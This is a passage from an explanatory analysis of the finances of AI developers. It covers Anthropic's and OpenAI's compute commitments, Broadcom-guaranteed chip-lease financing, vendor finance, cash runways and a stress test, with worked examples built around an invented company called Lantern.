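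Anthropic has also agreed to buy capacity based on Google's AI chips (TPUs), for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices and how much capacity arrives. Adding $150 billion for the TPU capacity and $125.2 billion for the leased chips to $475 billion gives almost exactly $750 billion, which is probably how Kahn reached the higher total. Forlini's range also includes the TPU estimate. Anthropic leaves the estimate out of its main table of obligations, and it isn't clear whether the $900.9 billion includes it.

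Rijo reports that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and the amendment. Using the new Google figure with the old total would therefore mix amounts from two dates.

Adding up individual contracts is also difficult because the companies don't name all of them. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company that the prospectus never names. A reported $6.8 billion deal with CoreWeave, another company that rents out computing power, appears in a company press release but in none of CoreWeave's securities filings. For most purposes, the $900.9 billion is the best figure because Anthropic calculated it and published a schedule with it. But it covers everything signed, including money Anthropic may never owe.

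### OpenAI's totals

OpenAI's largest spending totals include announced plans that are not binding because no contract backs them. In November 2025 Sam Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, a figure that combined signed cloud contracts with chip and data-centre projects that were not yet firm orders. In February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030.

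The $600 billion was a spending target for a shorter period than the $1.4 trillion, so the two figures are not directly comparable, and OpenAI had not cancelled $800 billion of contracts. The figures still suggest that OpenAI had scaled back, from an average of $175 billion a year ($1.4 trillion over eight years) to $120 billion a year ($600 billion over the five years from 2026 to 2030). Part of that gap could be because OpenAI had always expected to spend the most in the early 2030s.

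Two more totals for OpenAI appeared in 2026, $750 billion and $856 billion. Either could be a sum of contracts, a plan or a mixture of both, and OpenAI has not published a schedule that would show which. OpenAI's $250 billion promise to Microsoft is firmer because it is in a signed contract. OpenAI also signed a contract with Oracle in 2025, reportedly worth about $300 billion over five years.

Outsiders therefore can't compare the two companies' minimum payments until OpenAI publishes a prospectus of its own. Anthropic's $900.9 billion figure extends to 2045 and comes from a securities filing, so OpenAI's lower figure of $856 billion doesn't show that it owes less.

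### Customers who can leave

Anthropic buys compute years ahead but sells most of it as customers use it. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from business customers who pay by usage. Many of the company's customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet provided. That is less than two months' revenue at the third-quarter rate. Even if Anthropic received the full $10.8 billion in the year from October, it would cover about 15% of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic is due to pay in that year.

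Fixed costs make profits rise and fall faster than revenue. In the third quarter Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and a compute bill of $9.9 billion, which left $7.1 billion for everything else. If revenue had been a quarter lower and the compute bill the same, $2.9 billion would have been left, about 60% less.

The same effect helped Anthropic as it grew. According to Zinner, Anthropic's compute costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later. Anthropic says the ratio improved because its revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had already reserved.

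The $10.8 billion makes Anthropic's position look weaker than it has been in practice. Customers who can leave have mostly been spending more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier, including those who have since left, now spend about nine times as much in total. But most customers have no contract that would stop them from quickly cutting their spending if a rival offered a better or cheaper model.

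Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts that set a minimum spend and can't be cancelled. These are also take-or-pay contracts, with Anthropic as the seller. They make its income more predictable, but it gives up some revenue through the discounts.

### The price of compute at short notice

Anthropic could have reserved less capacity and rented more when it needed it, but it would probably have paid more for the rented compute. In the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill for the quarter, because demand had outgrown its reserved capacity. It said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year contracts.

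Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose by 77% from the second quarter, while revenue rose by 47%, so these costs went from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. The company says short-term compute was the main reason its adjusted operating margin, which excludes some non-cash costs, fell from 19% to 15%.

Anthropic hasn't published the price difference between short-term and long-term compute, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how much its late purchases cost it. If short-term compute cost 13% more, buying the same amount under long-term contracts would have saved about $575 million, slightly more than the quarter's operating loss. If it cost 50% more, the saving would have been about $1.7 billion.

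Much of this compute may have come from SpaceX, which reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from "Customer B". Bloomberg later reported that Customer B was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors note that this revenue is close to Anthropic's $5.0 billion but treat the link as unproven, since neither company has confirmed it.

Under its June terms with SpaceX, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $3,850 per chip per month. That is about $5.27 per chip per hour if the chips run all day and night. The equivalent price in Anthropic's long-term contracts isn't public, and those contracts may cover different chips, so the extra amount it paid can't be calculated from these figures.

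One advantage of short-term compute is that Anthropic can stop buying it. The earlier example kept the compute bill fixed while revenue fell, but with half the bill on short-term contracts, Anthropic could cut it within months. It plans to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its new sites open. That should lower its costs while customers keep buying, but it would have fewer costs to cut if they stopped.

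### The case for reserving early, and the risks

Anthropic argues that it has to reserve computing capacity early because it is scarce and data centres take years to build. It also depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop competing AI products, and it warns in the prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". A contract signed years ahead gives Anthropic some protection if they do.

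To see the trade-off, suppose Lantern has to decide now how much compute to reserve for 2029. Reserving a unit now costs $1 million, renting one at the last minute costs $1.5 million, and each unit that customers use brings in $2 million. Customers will want either 100 units or 50. The table shows what Lantern would have left after paying for compute, in millions of dollars.

| Lantern's choice | Customers want 100 units | Customers want 50 units |
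|---|---|---|
| Reserve 100 units | 100 | 0 |
| Reserve 60 units and rent more if needed | 80 | 40 |
| Reserve 60 units, with none to rent later | 60 | 40 |

If Lantern can always rent more, the large reservation is the better choice only if the chance of high demand is above two in three. If there may be nothing left to rent, that threshold falls to one in two. So early reservation becomes more attractive as the shortage gets worse, even though an unused unit costs just as much. The example leaves out customers who would go to a competitor and not come back.

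Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same choice at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. He said that too little capacity could send customers to competitors, while too much could leave Anthropic without enough revenue to pay for it. To limit the second risk, the company plans for a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If those forecasts are right, it should do better about nine times in ten.

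The third quarter suggests that Anthropic had been cautious, because it had reserved too little and had to buy more at a higher price. But Anthropic made most of its largest commitments after Amodei's comments. It signed with Google in March 2026, Amazon in April and SpaceX from May onwards, after exceptional growth that probably raised its forecasts. The 10th percentile of an optimistic forecast can still be too high, and Anthropic has only a few years of sales on which to base its revenue forecasts for the 2030s.

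## Borrowing, leased chips and supplier guarantees

Before Anthropic can lease a chip, someone else has to buy it, usually with borrowed money. Lenders are wary of providing tens of billions of dollars directly to a young company that has rarely made a profit. Rating agencies such as Moody's grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and many insurers and pension funds limit how much debt they hold from borrowers without a good grade. OpenAI has no credit rating. It announced a $4 billion bank credit line in October 2024, and Anthropic announced one for $2.5 billion in May 2025, but neither would pay for one of the large chip orders developers now place.

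Lenders therefore take the chips as collateral. A financially stronger company, often the chips' supplier, also promises to cover part of the lenders' loss if the developer stops paying.

### How a chip lease works

Suppose Lantern, the invented developer, needs $100 million of chips. A special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only for this deal, buys them. Its owner puts in $5 million. The vehicle borrows $80 million at 6% from senior lenders, who are repaid first, and $15 million at 10% from junior lenders, who are repaid next.

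Lantern leases the chips for five years at $26 million a year. In the first year, $19 million of that rent repays debt, $6.3 million pays interest and the remaining $0.7 million goes to the vehicle's owner. If Lantern makes every payment, the lenders are fully repaid after five years and the owner still has the chips.

The supplier then adds a residual-value guarantee. If Lantern defaults and the vehicle can't sell the chips for enough to repay the senior lenders, the supplier pays the difference. The senior lenders can rely on the supplier's credit as well as Lantern's, so they charge less.

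Lantern's accounts would include the vehicle's debt only if Lantern both directed the vehicle's most important activities and stood to bear its losses or receive its gains. In these deals, the developer usually doesn't meet both conditions.

### The $35 billion financing for Anthropic

In June 2026 a vehicle of this kind raised about $35 billion to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a chip company, helps Google design the chips. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone supplied or arranged much of the money. The chips were to go into data centres run by Fluidstack from mid-2026, according to Quartz (2026).

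The deal closed. 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Wallstreetcn article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, described it as complete on 6 June. Broadcom told the SEC that on 8 June an unnamed "investor partner" took over contracts to buy racks of chips and lease them to an unnamed customer. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, identifies the investor as Apollo and the customer as Anthropic by matching the filing with the companies' public announcements.

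When the deal closed, the lenders had promised the $35 billion but would pay it in stages over several years. Apollo (2026) described the financing as "committed, certain capital across a multi-year draw schedule".

The terms in the table come from 董 and from The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*, except Broadcom's maximum, which comes from its SEC filing. Those listed in the first row are the first to lose money if Anthropic defaults.

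| Who bears the loss | Amount, in billions of dollars | What they earn |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas SP, an Apollo business that owns the vehicle | 0.8 | Whatever is left after the lenders |
| Junior noteholders | 4.5 | 8.5% interest |
| Broadcom, as guarantor | Up to 29 | Revenue from its work on the chips |
| Senior noteholders (A1 and A2) | 6 and 24 | One percentage point above US government bonds on A1; 5.75% on A2 |

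According to 董, investors are paying full price for the junior notes, but The Paypers mentions a discount of one or two cents on the dollar, which would raise the true return slightly above 8.5%.

Broadcom's exposure rises as the racks go into use and falls as Anthropic pays its rent. The maximum exposure is slightly below the $30 billion of senior notes, perhaps because Anthropic will already have paid some rent by the time the last racks arrive.

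### Who loses if the developer stops paying

If Anthropic missed its rent for long enough, the vehicle would sell the chips and repay the senior noteholders first. According to 董, Broadcom would then cover any shortfall on their notes in full. Atlas SP and the junior noteholders would get nothing unless the sale raised more than the vehicle owed on the senior notes. The senior noteholders would lose money only if Broadcom failed to pay or the shortfall exceeded the maximum it had guaranteed.

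If chip prices were low, Broadcom could take over the lease instead, which its filing lists as an option. It could then try to find a new user for the racks and wait for prices to recover, but it would have to pay the rent in the meantime.

The guarantee costs Broadcom money only if the chips lose value faster than the rent repays the debt. Lantern, for example, repays $16 million of the senior loan and $3 million of the junior one each year. The next table shows the result, in millions of dollars, if Lantern defaulted at the end of any given year, assuming the chips' resale price falls by 40% a year.

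| Default at the end of | Senior debt left | Junior debt left | Chips sell for | Junior lenders lose | Supplier pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 64 | 12 | 60 | 12 | 4 |
| Year 2 | 48 | 9 | 36 | 9 | 12 |
| Year 3 | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 10 |
| Year 4 | 16 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 3 |

The supplier's bill is highest after two years, when the chips have lost $64 million in value but Lantern has repaid only $38 million. If prices fell by 20% a year instead, the chips would sell for $80 million after one year and $64 million after two, enough at either point to repay all the lenders.

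A default and a fall in chip prices would probably happen at the same time. Anthropic is most likely to miss its rent when demand for AI is weak, and other companies would then have little use for the chips. The vehicle would also be trying to sell more than a gigawatt's worth of them. TPUs may be harder to resell than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies have software that runs on them, although Google might want them back.

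Cape Fear Advisors found no estimate of the chips' resale value in any of the companies' filings. Outsiders know the most Broadcom could owe, but without such an estimate they can't work out how much it would probably lose.

### A larger deal, and rent that Anthropic need not pay in cash

By August, Broadcom was seeking more than $60 billion in further debt for Anthropic's chips, according to The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*. On 26 October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion financing through a new vehicle, with the first chips due in 2027. The lenders had committed the money, though the three banks were still arranging the senior part.

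Two people familiar with the deal told Reuters that the senior debt was about $43.5 billion (KSL, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion to finance Broadcom AI*). Broadcom is guaranteeing an equal amount. That guarantee and the June maximum add up to $72.5 billion, about seven times the $10.5 billion in cash that its operations generated in the quarter to 3 May.

Broadcom's real exposure at any one time should be lower. The June guarantee will shrink as Anthropic pays rent, the new one won't reach its peak until later, and the chips would have some resale value. But both guarantees depend on Anthropic, and if it defaulted on one lease, it would probably default on the other. Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom made several such deals in a short time.

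Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, which Anthropic can use only for the quarterly fees on its chip lease. To borrow, Anthropic gives Broadcom a note, a written promise to pay later, in place of that quarter's fee, so Broadcom never hands over any cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) takes these terms from the contracts that Anthropic published with its prospectus.

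The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. Over five years, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9%, or about $1.90 billion at 13%. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, so Broadcom could end up owning part of its customer.

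The $42 billion would cover about a third of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has agreed to pay for its five-year TPU lease, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, another Reuters report. A developer short of cash could keep its chips for several quarters this way. But certain defaults would make much of the remaining rent due at once and restrict Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. The facility would therefore help in a mild cash shortage, provided Anthropic draws on it before it defaults.

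In April 2026 Anthropic also had to deposit some of its own cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more.

If a vehicle owns the chips, its lenders need cash, which the notes don't provide. Broadcom, or a financing partner it can bring in, would presumably have to pay the vehicle and wait for Anthropic to repay the notes. Anthropic expected to issue no notes before its listing.

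### Nvidia's support for OpenAI and xAI

Nvidia was negotiating a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI, according to trend.at's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chips* (2026), an Austrian news report from 1 October. That is more than three times the combined maximum of Broadcom's two guarantees. The companies had published no terms, so it isn't clear whether Nvidia would cover OpenAI's rent, its loans or the resale value of its chips. Any of these would let lenders rely on Nvidia's credit while OpenAI has no rating of its own.

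OpenAI may also borrow through Broadcom. Broadcom (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as intended users when it announced its financing programme with Apollo and Blackstone. The programme is meant to pay for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2028, but the June financing vehicle covered little more than one gigawatt.

xAI's chip vehicle shares the risk differently. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the vehicle planned to raise about $20 billion, buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI for five years. About $7.5 billion was to come from shareholders, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia, and up to $12.5 billion from lenders. As a shareholder, Nvidia would be among the first to lose money if xAI stopped paying, but it could lose only what it had put in. Broadcom loses money only after Anthropic's junior lenders have lost theirs, but could then owe up to $29 billion.

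Shareholders' equity also gives lenders more protection in xAI's vehicle than in Anthropic's June vehicle. Equity was to supply more than a third of the money for xAI's vehicle, but it supplied about 2% for Anthropic's, where the lenders' main protection was Broadcom's guarantee.

### How supplier money comes back as revenue

When a supplier invests in a developer and the developer spends the money on the supplier's products, the supplier can report both a sale and a gain on its shares in the developer. Suppose a chipmaker pays $100 million for a fifth of Lantern, and Lantern spends the $100 million on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $40 million to make. The chipmaker reports $100 million of revenue and $60 million of profit. A year later, another investor buys a few shares at a price that values Lantern at $1 billion. The chipmaker's stake is now worth $200 million, so it reports a gain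 of $100 million.

The chipmaker has reported $160 million of profit in total but has $40 million less cash than when it started. Lantern, its customer, may still prove to be worth its valuation. But until Lantern earns money from its own customers or the chipmaker sells its shares in Lantern, the profit depends on what investors think Lantern is worth.

Google is in roughly this position with Anthropic. It supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud services, and Cape Fear Advisors put its stake in the company at about 14% before the listing. When a funding round set a higher price for Anthropic's shares, Google could record a gain. Google Cloud's $462.3 billion of contracted future sales includes Anthropic's orders, but Google doesn't publish how much of the total they make up.

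Suppliers also tie some of their funding to the developer's growth. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic has blacked out. The contracts also show that Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12%, a figure Amazon had not published.

Broadcom's growth now depends heavily on Anthropic. Trend.at expects Anthropic to account for about a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027. Broadcom projects about $115 billion in AI chip revenue for its 2027 financial year, so Anthropic's share would be roughly $38 billion. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financier creates "potential conflicts of interest".

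### Ordinary vendor finance or inflated demand

Suppliers have long lent to their customers, a practice known as vendor finance. Carmakers lend to drivers, and aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. A supplier is often well placed to lend because it understands the equipment and knows who else might buy it. Anthropic also has real customers, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. On this view, Broadcom is helping a fast-growing customer pay for machines that people are already paying to use.

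Sceptics worry that the financing makes demand look stronger than it is. If a supplier lends a developer the money for an order, the order is evidence that the supplier will take a risk, but not that customers will pay enough for the finished service. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that the market has made "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support the financing. Competition can make the problem worse. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, thinks Broadcom is "having to follow suit" because Nvidia uses its own finances to win sales.

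Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel did something similar in the late 1990s, when they lent new phone companies money to buy their equipment. When many of those customers failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and future orders.

The best way to tell the two cases apart would be to look at what lenders do without a supplier's protection. In June, investors put about $5.3 billion, or 15% of the total, into the Anthropic vehicle without Broadcom's support. In October, Broadcom did not guarantee about $19.5 billion, or 31% of the total. The increase could mean lenders have become more confident in Anthropic. But they did not announce the interest rate on the October junior debt, so they may instead be charging more for the risk.

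Anthropic's use of Broadcom's notes will be another clue. Anthropic has little reason to borrow at 9% while it has plenty of cash from its listing. If it started issuing many notes, that would probably mean its customers' payments weren't covering its rent. If it kept paying in cash from sales to customers who don't depend on the same suppliers for money, that would support the vendor-finance view.

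Chip rental prices measure demand more directly, and the premium Anthropic paid for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 pointed to a shortage. High rents make it easier for a vehicle to find a new tenant after a default. But Anthropic is one of the largest renters, so if it stopped renting, prices could fall sharply just when lenders needed them to stay high.

Unsold servers would be a warning sign, but supplier money can hide them too. Nvidia rents unused computing capacity from cloud companies, according to trend.at. The cloud company is then paid for servers that no AI developer or other outside customer wanted.

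## How long the money would last

A developer's runway is the time until its available cash runs out. The simplest way to estimate it is a division:

Runway in months = available cash ÷ monthly cash burn

A company with $120 million that burns $10 million a month has 12 months. This assumes that burn stays the same, which is rarely true of a frontier developer. Its compute bills jump when a new data centre opens, its revenue can double in a few months, and investors may owe it instalments on fixed dates. A fuller method goes month by month:

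Closing cash = opening cash + committed funding due + customers' payments − operating costs − obligations due

Each month's closing cash becomes the next month's opening cash. The runway ends the first month that closing cash is below the minimum the company needs. That minimum is above zero because salaries and suppliers' bills are often due before customers pay.

Lantern, the invented developer, starts its second year with $152 million, including the first $40 million from its new investor. Another $20 million is committed for 1 July, and a further $40 million depends on a listing. Lantern burned $68 million in its first year, and at that rate its $152 million would last about 27 months.

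For the fuller method, suppose that each month Lantern receives $6 million from customers and spends $5 million on its new compute contract and $9 million on salaries, equipment and everything else. In January it must pay the $20 million it owes its cloud company. It needs to keep at least $10 million in the bank.

| Funding counted | Total, in millions of dollars | First month below the minimum |
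|---|---|---|
| Received only | 152 | Month 16 |
| Received and committed | 172 | Month 18 |
| Received, committed and contingent | 212 | Month 23 |

The fuller method gives an estimate 11 months shorter than the simple one, mostly because Lantern's costs have grown since its first year. The last row is the least reliable, because a company that is running out of money may not be able to list its shares.

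### OpenAI's cash and burn

OpenAI is private and doesn't publish its accounts, so these figures come from people who know its finances. It had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI预计今年现金消耗将飙升至450亿美元 远高于年初预计的250亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news summary. It is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

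The table compares, in billions of dollars, these forecasts with OpenAI's 2025 results and its February forecasts. Most of the figures come from 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, and the 2025 revenue comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The last column is the sum of revenue and cash burn, which roughly equals cash spending if customers pay promptly.

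| | Revenue | Cash burn | Implied cash spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| 2026, February forecast | About 30 | 25 | 55 |
| 2026, latest forecast | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| 2027, latest forecast | 105 | 40 | 145 |

OpenAI now expects about $5 billion more revenue in 2026 than it did in February, but it also expects to burn $20 billion more cash, so it must be spending about $25 billion more than it had planned. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) attributes most of the burn to compute contracts and hardware, including a custom chip called Jalapeno and a consumer device.

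A burn of $45 billion a year averages $3.75 billion a month. At that rate, the $20 billion OpenAI wants from its current round would last about five months, and the $11 billion investors had promised by early November would last about three. Both estimates are slightly too long, because OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves $41.3 billion for April to December, or about $4.6 billion a month. At that pace, $20 billion would last a little over four months.

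In July, OpenAI also gave investors a longer forecast, which projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to a *Financial Times* report that Dina cites. If that total still holds and OpenAI burns $85 billion in the first two years, it would burn another $193 billion in the last three, or about $64 billion a year. OpenAI had probably burned about $31 billion of the total by the end of September, which leaves $247 billion to fund. Its cash would cover $100 billion of that, so it would have to raise the other $147 billion or so from investors or lenders by the end of 2030, and more to keep a reserve.

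The next table applies both methods to OpenAI, starting from $100 billion on 30 September 2026. The simple method uses a burn of $3.75 billion a month. The fuller one uses $14 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, $40 billion in 2027 and $64 billion a year after that. It also sets a minimum balance of $20 billion, about seven weeks of OpenAI's planned spending for 2027.

| Funding counted | Simple method | Fuller method |
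|---|---|---|
| Received: $100 billion | 27 months, to December 2028 | Below the minimum in May 2028 |
| Plus $11 billion promised in the current round | 30 months, to March 2029 | July 2028 |
| Plus the other $9 billion of the round | 32 months, to May 2029 | September 2028 |

The $11 billion counts as committed only if the investors have signed binding contracts. The last row treats the $9 billion as contingent capital, although no investor is known to have promised it. Amazon has already paid the $35 billion that was once contingent. If Nvidia or SoftBank still owed part of their March investments at the end of September, OpenAI's money would last about one month longer for every $5 billion owed.

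OpenAI has enough cash for well over a year if its forecasts are right. It also plans to raise more by listing its shares in the first half of 2027 and by borrowing.

### OpenAI's losses and its revenue forecast

OpenAI's losses are a poor measure of how fast it uses up cash. Stan reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026) that the company spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development. Its operating loss was about $21 billion, but it burned only $8 billion in cash.

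Journalists reported two figures for OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion. The larger figure includes $2.6 billion of shares for staff, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Without that cost, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter.

However, OpenAI's burn no longer seems to be smaller than its losses. If the forecast for 2026 is right, burn will average about $13.8 billion a quarter from April to December, slightly more than even the larger loss. Repaying loans and buying its own servers probably don't explain this. Dina (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, that the company had no debt and spent only $46 million a quarter on equipment. OpenAI may be paying some suppliers in advance, but outsiders can't check that without a cash-flow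 statement.

The forecast for 2027 depends on revenue tripling. OpenAI took in about $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, and it expects nearly $13 billion in the fourth. To reach $105 billion next year, its revenue would have to keep growing by about 30% every quarter, the rate it expects this quarter. OpenAI plans to spend $145 billion in 2027, so it would burn $40 billion even if it met the forecast. If revenue came in just 10% lower and spending stayed the same, it would burn $50.5 billion, about 26% more.

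The revenue figures that OpenAI gives investors may be unreliable. In October it reported a run-rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026).

### What Anthropic's listing raised

Anthropic's listing raised more than the $81 billion reported when it set its share price. The banks then bought all the extra shares their option covered, and seven companies bought shares in a private sale at the same price. The final figures, which Anthropic (2026) published on 20 November, show why some reports put the total above $100 billion.

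| Part of the listing | Shares, in millions | Total, in billions of dollars | Paid to Anthropic, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main offering | 980 | 81.3 | 79.4 |
| Banks' option | 147 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Private sale | 313 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Total | 1,440 | 119.5 | 117.6 |

Existing shareholders received the other $2 billion or so, and Anthropic still has to deduct the banks' fees from its share. The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All of them sell chips, memory or computing power for AI, so about 22% of the money Anthropic received came from its supply chain. Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares in this sale, but Anthropic didn't say how much each company bought.

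### How much cash Anthropic has

Before the listing, Tully counted $122 billion in Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at the end of June, while Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand, out of $141 billion raised. The larger figure probably includes assets that Tully leaves out, such as longer-term investments or the cash that Anthropic has to keep on deposit for Broadcom. The smaller figure is safer for estimating how long the money would last, because Anthropic may not be able to spend the rest when a bill is due. By either count, Anthropic had used less than $20 billion of its investors' money since it was founded.

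Anthropic then had a positive cash flow of $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 财联社's *OpenAI“烧钱”猛如虎* (2026). Adding that and the $117.6 billion from the listing to Tully's figure gives about $242 billion, not counting fees or anything Anthropic has earned or spent since September.

Anthropic's net loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 hardly affects this total, because $72.4 billion of it was the non-cash charge for the rising value of its convertible notes. The operating loss was only $0.7 billion, so most of the remaining $7.6 billion or so came from items outside day-to-day operations.

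Tully calculated that Anthropic's free cash flow over the same six months was about $3.45 billion. Mowshowitz regards the notes as already converted in practice, which would mean Anthropic never has to repay them in cash.

### Anthropic's cash against its bills

The simple formula can't give a runway for Anthropic because the company wasn't burning cash. But its signed contracts commit it to paying $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Its cash would cover the first year's payments more than three times over, but only about half of what is due by the end of 2030. Customers, or new investors and lenders, would have to supply the rest.

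Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion is equivalent to about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the contracts cost in the first year. Its adjusted operating margin of 15% implies that it spent about $14.4 billion in the quarter, excluding some non-cash costs. Compute and infrastructure took $9.9 billion of that. Everything else cost $4.5 billion, equivalent to $18 billion a year, which Anthropic would have to pay on top of the contracts. If revenue stopped growing, it would therefore burn about $21 billion in the first year, which it could easily afford.

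The years after that are harder, because the contracts then cost an average of $117 billion a year. Anthropic's costs are already rising quickly. It spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the entire first half, when it spent $8.9 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Its revenue growth also slowed in the third quarter, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Revenue rose by about 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by 47% from the second to the third.

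Growth of 47% a quarter is still very fast, and Anthropic could meet these bills with much slower growth. But its revenue figure includes more than OpenAI's does. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Part of Anthropic's $17.0 billion therefore goes to the partners as a cost.

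### A stress test

Suppose both companies' revenue stopped growing in October 2026 and neither could raise any more money. How long could each keep paying its bills? The test makes these assumptions:

- OpenAI takes in $10 billion a quarter and Anthropic $17.0 billion, as in the third quarter. OpenAI's revenue in 2027 would then be $40 billion instead of $105 billion. Anthropic hasn't published a forecast for comparison.
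- Customers pay in the same quarter in which the companies record the revenue.
- OpenAI starts October with $100 billion. Anthropic starts with $242 billion, as if it had already listed.
- OpenAI spends $27 billion in the fourth quarter, which is its expected revenue plus a burn of $14 billion. In 2027 it either spends the $145 billion it has planned or keeps spending $27 billion a quarter.
- Anthropic pays $70.7 billion for its contracts in the first year, then $380.9 billion in equal monthly amounts until the end of 2030. It buys no other compute and spends $4.5 billion a quarter on everything else.
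- Each company needs at least $20 billion in cash.
- Neither company earns interest, pays tax, borrows, delays payments to suppliers or receives any committed or contingent funding.

The second row shows the same test with revenue 25% below its third-quarter level. Each date is the first month in which the company would have less than $20 billion.

| Revenue | OpenAI, spending as planned | OpenAI, holding spending steady | Anthropic |
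|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the third quarter | August 2027 | December 2027 | September 2030 |
| A quarter lower | July 2027 | October 2027 | December 2029 |

Even large errors in the assumptions would not close the gap between the two companies. OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss was larger than all the operating losses in Anthropic's history combined, according to a *Financial Times* report that Dina cites. OpenAI also started the test with less than half as much cash as Anthropic. Completing its $20 billion round would delay OpenAI's dates in the first row by only two or three months.

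But the test favors Anthropic in one respect, because it counts only the contracts Anthropic has already signed, and Anthropic is likely to sign more before 2030. OpenAI's planned spending probably includes compute it hasn't yet ordered. OpenAI's contracts aren't public, so its spending can't be limited to signed contracts in the same way.

Other assumptions make both companies look worse off than they would be. At 4% interest, Anthropic would earn nearly $10 billion on its cash in the first year and OpenAI perhaps $3 billion. Anthropic could also end its SpaceX agreements, which would save about $3.1 billion a month from June 2027, or $59 billion by the end of 2028. If revenue stayed level without the SpaceX chips, these savings would keep Anthropic's cash above $20 billion until after 2030. Amazon's remaining $15 billion would add about three months, but only if Amazon delivered the computing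 capacity that releases it.

### Amodei's planning rule

Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by planning its compute purchases for a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei said he wouldn't buy for the best case because a developer that ordered compute expecting its revenue to grow tenfold every year could go bankrupt if that growth came a year late.

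Judging by the stress test, Anthropic's contracts seem cautious enough to fit this rule, at least for now. The company could pay until September 2030 even with zero growth, which is presumably well below the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

They look that way largely because of the listing. Without the $117.6 billion the listing raised, Anthropic's cash would have fallen below $20 billion in December 2028, 21 months earlier, on the same revenue. Anthropic had signed all the contracts in the published schedule before it received that money. It was planning to list by then, but a market crash in early November could have left it with half the cash to pay the same bills.

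### What a runway leaves out

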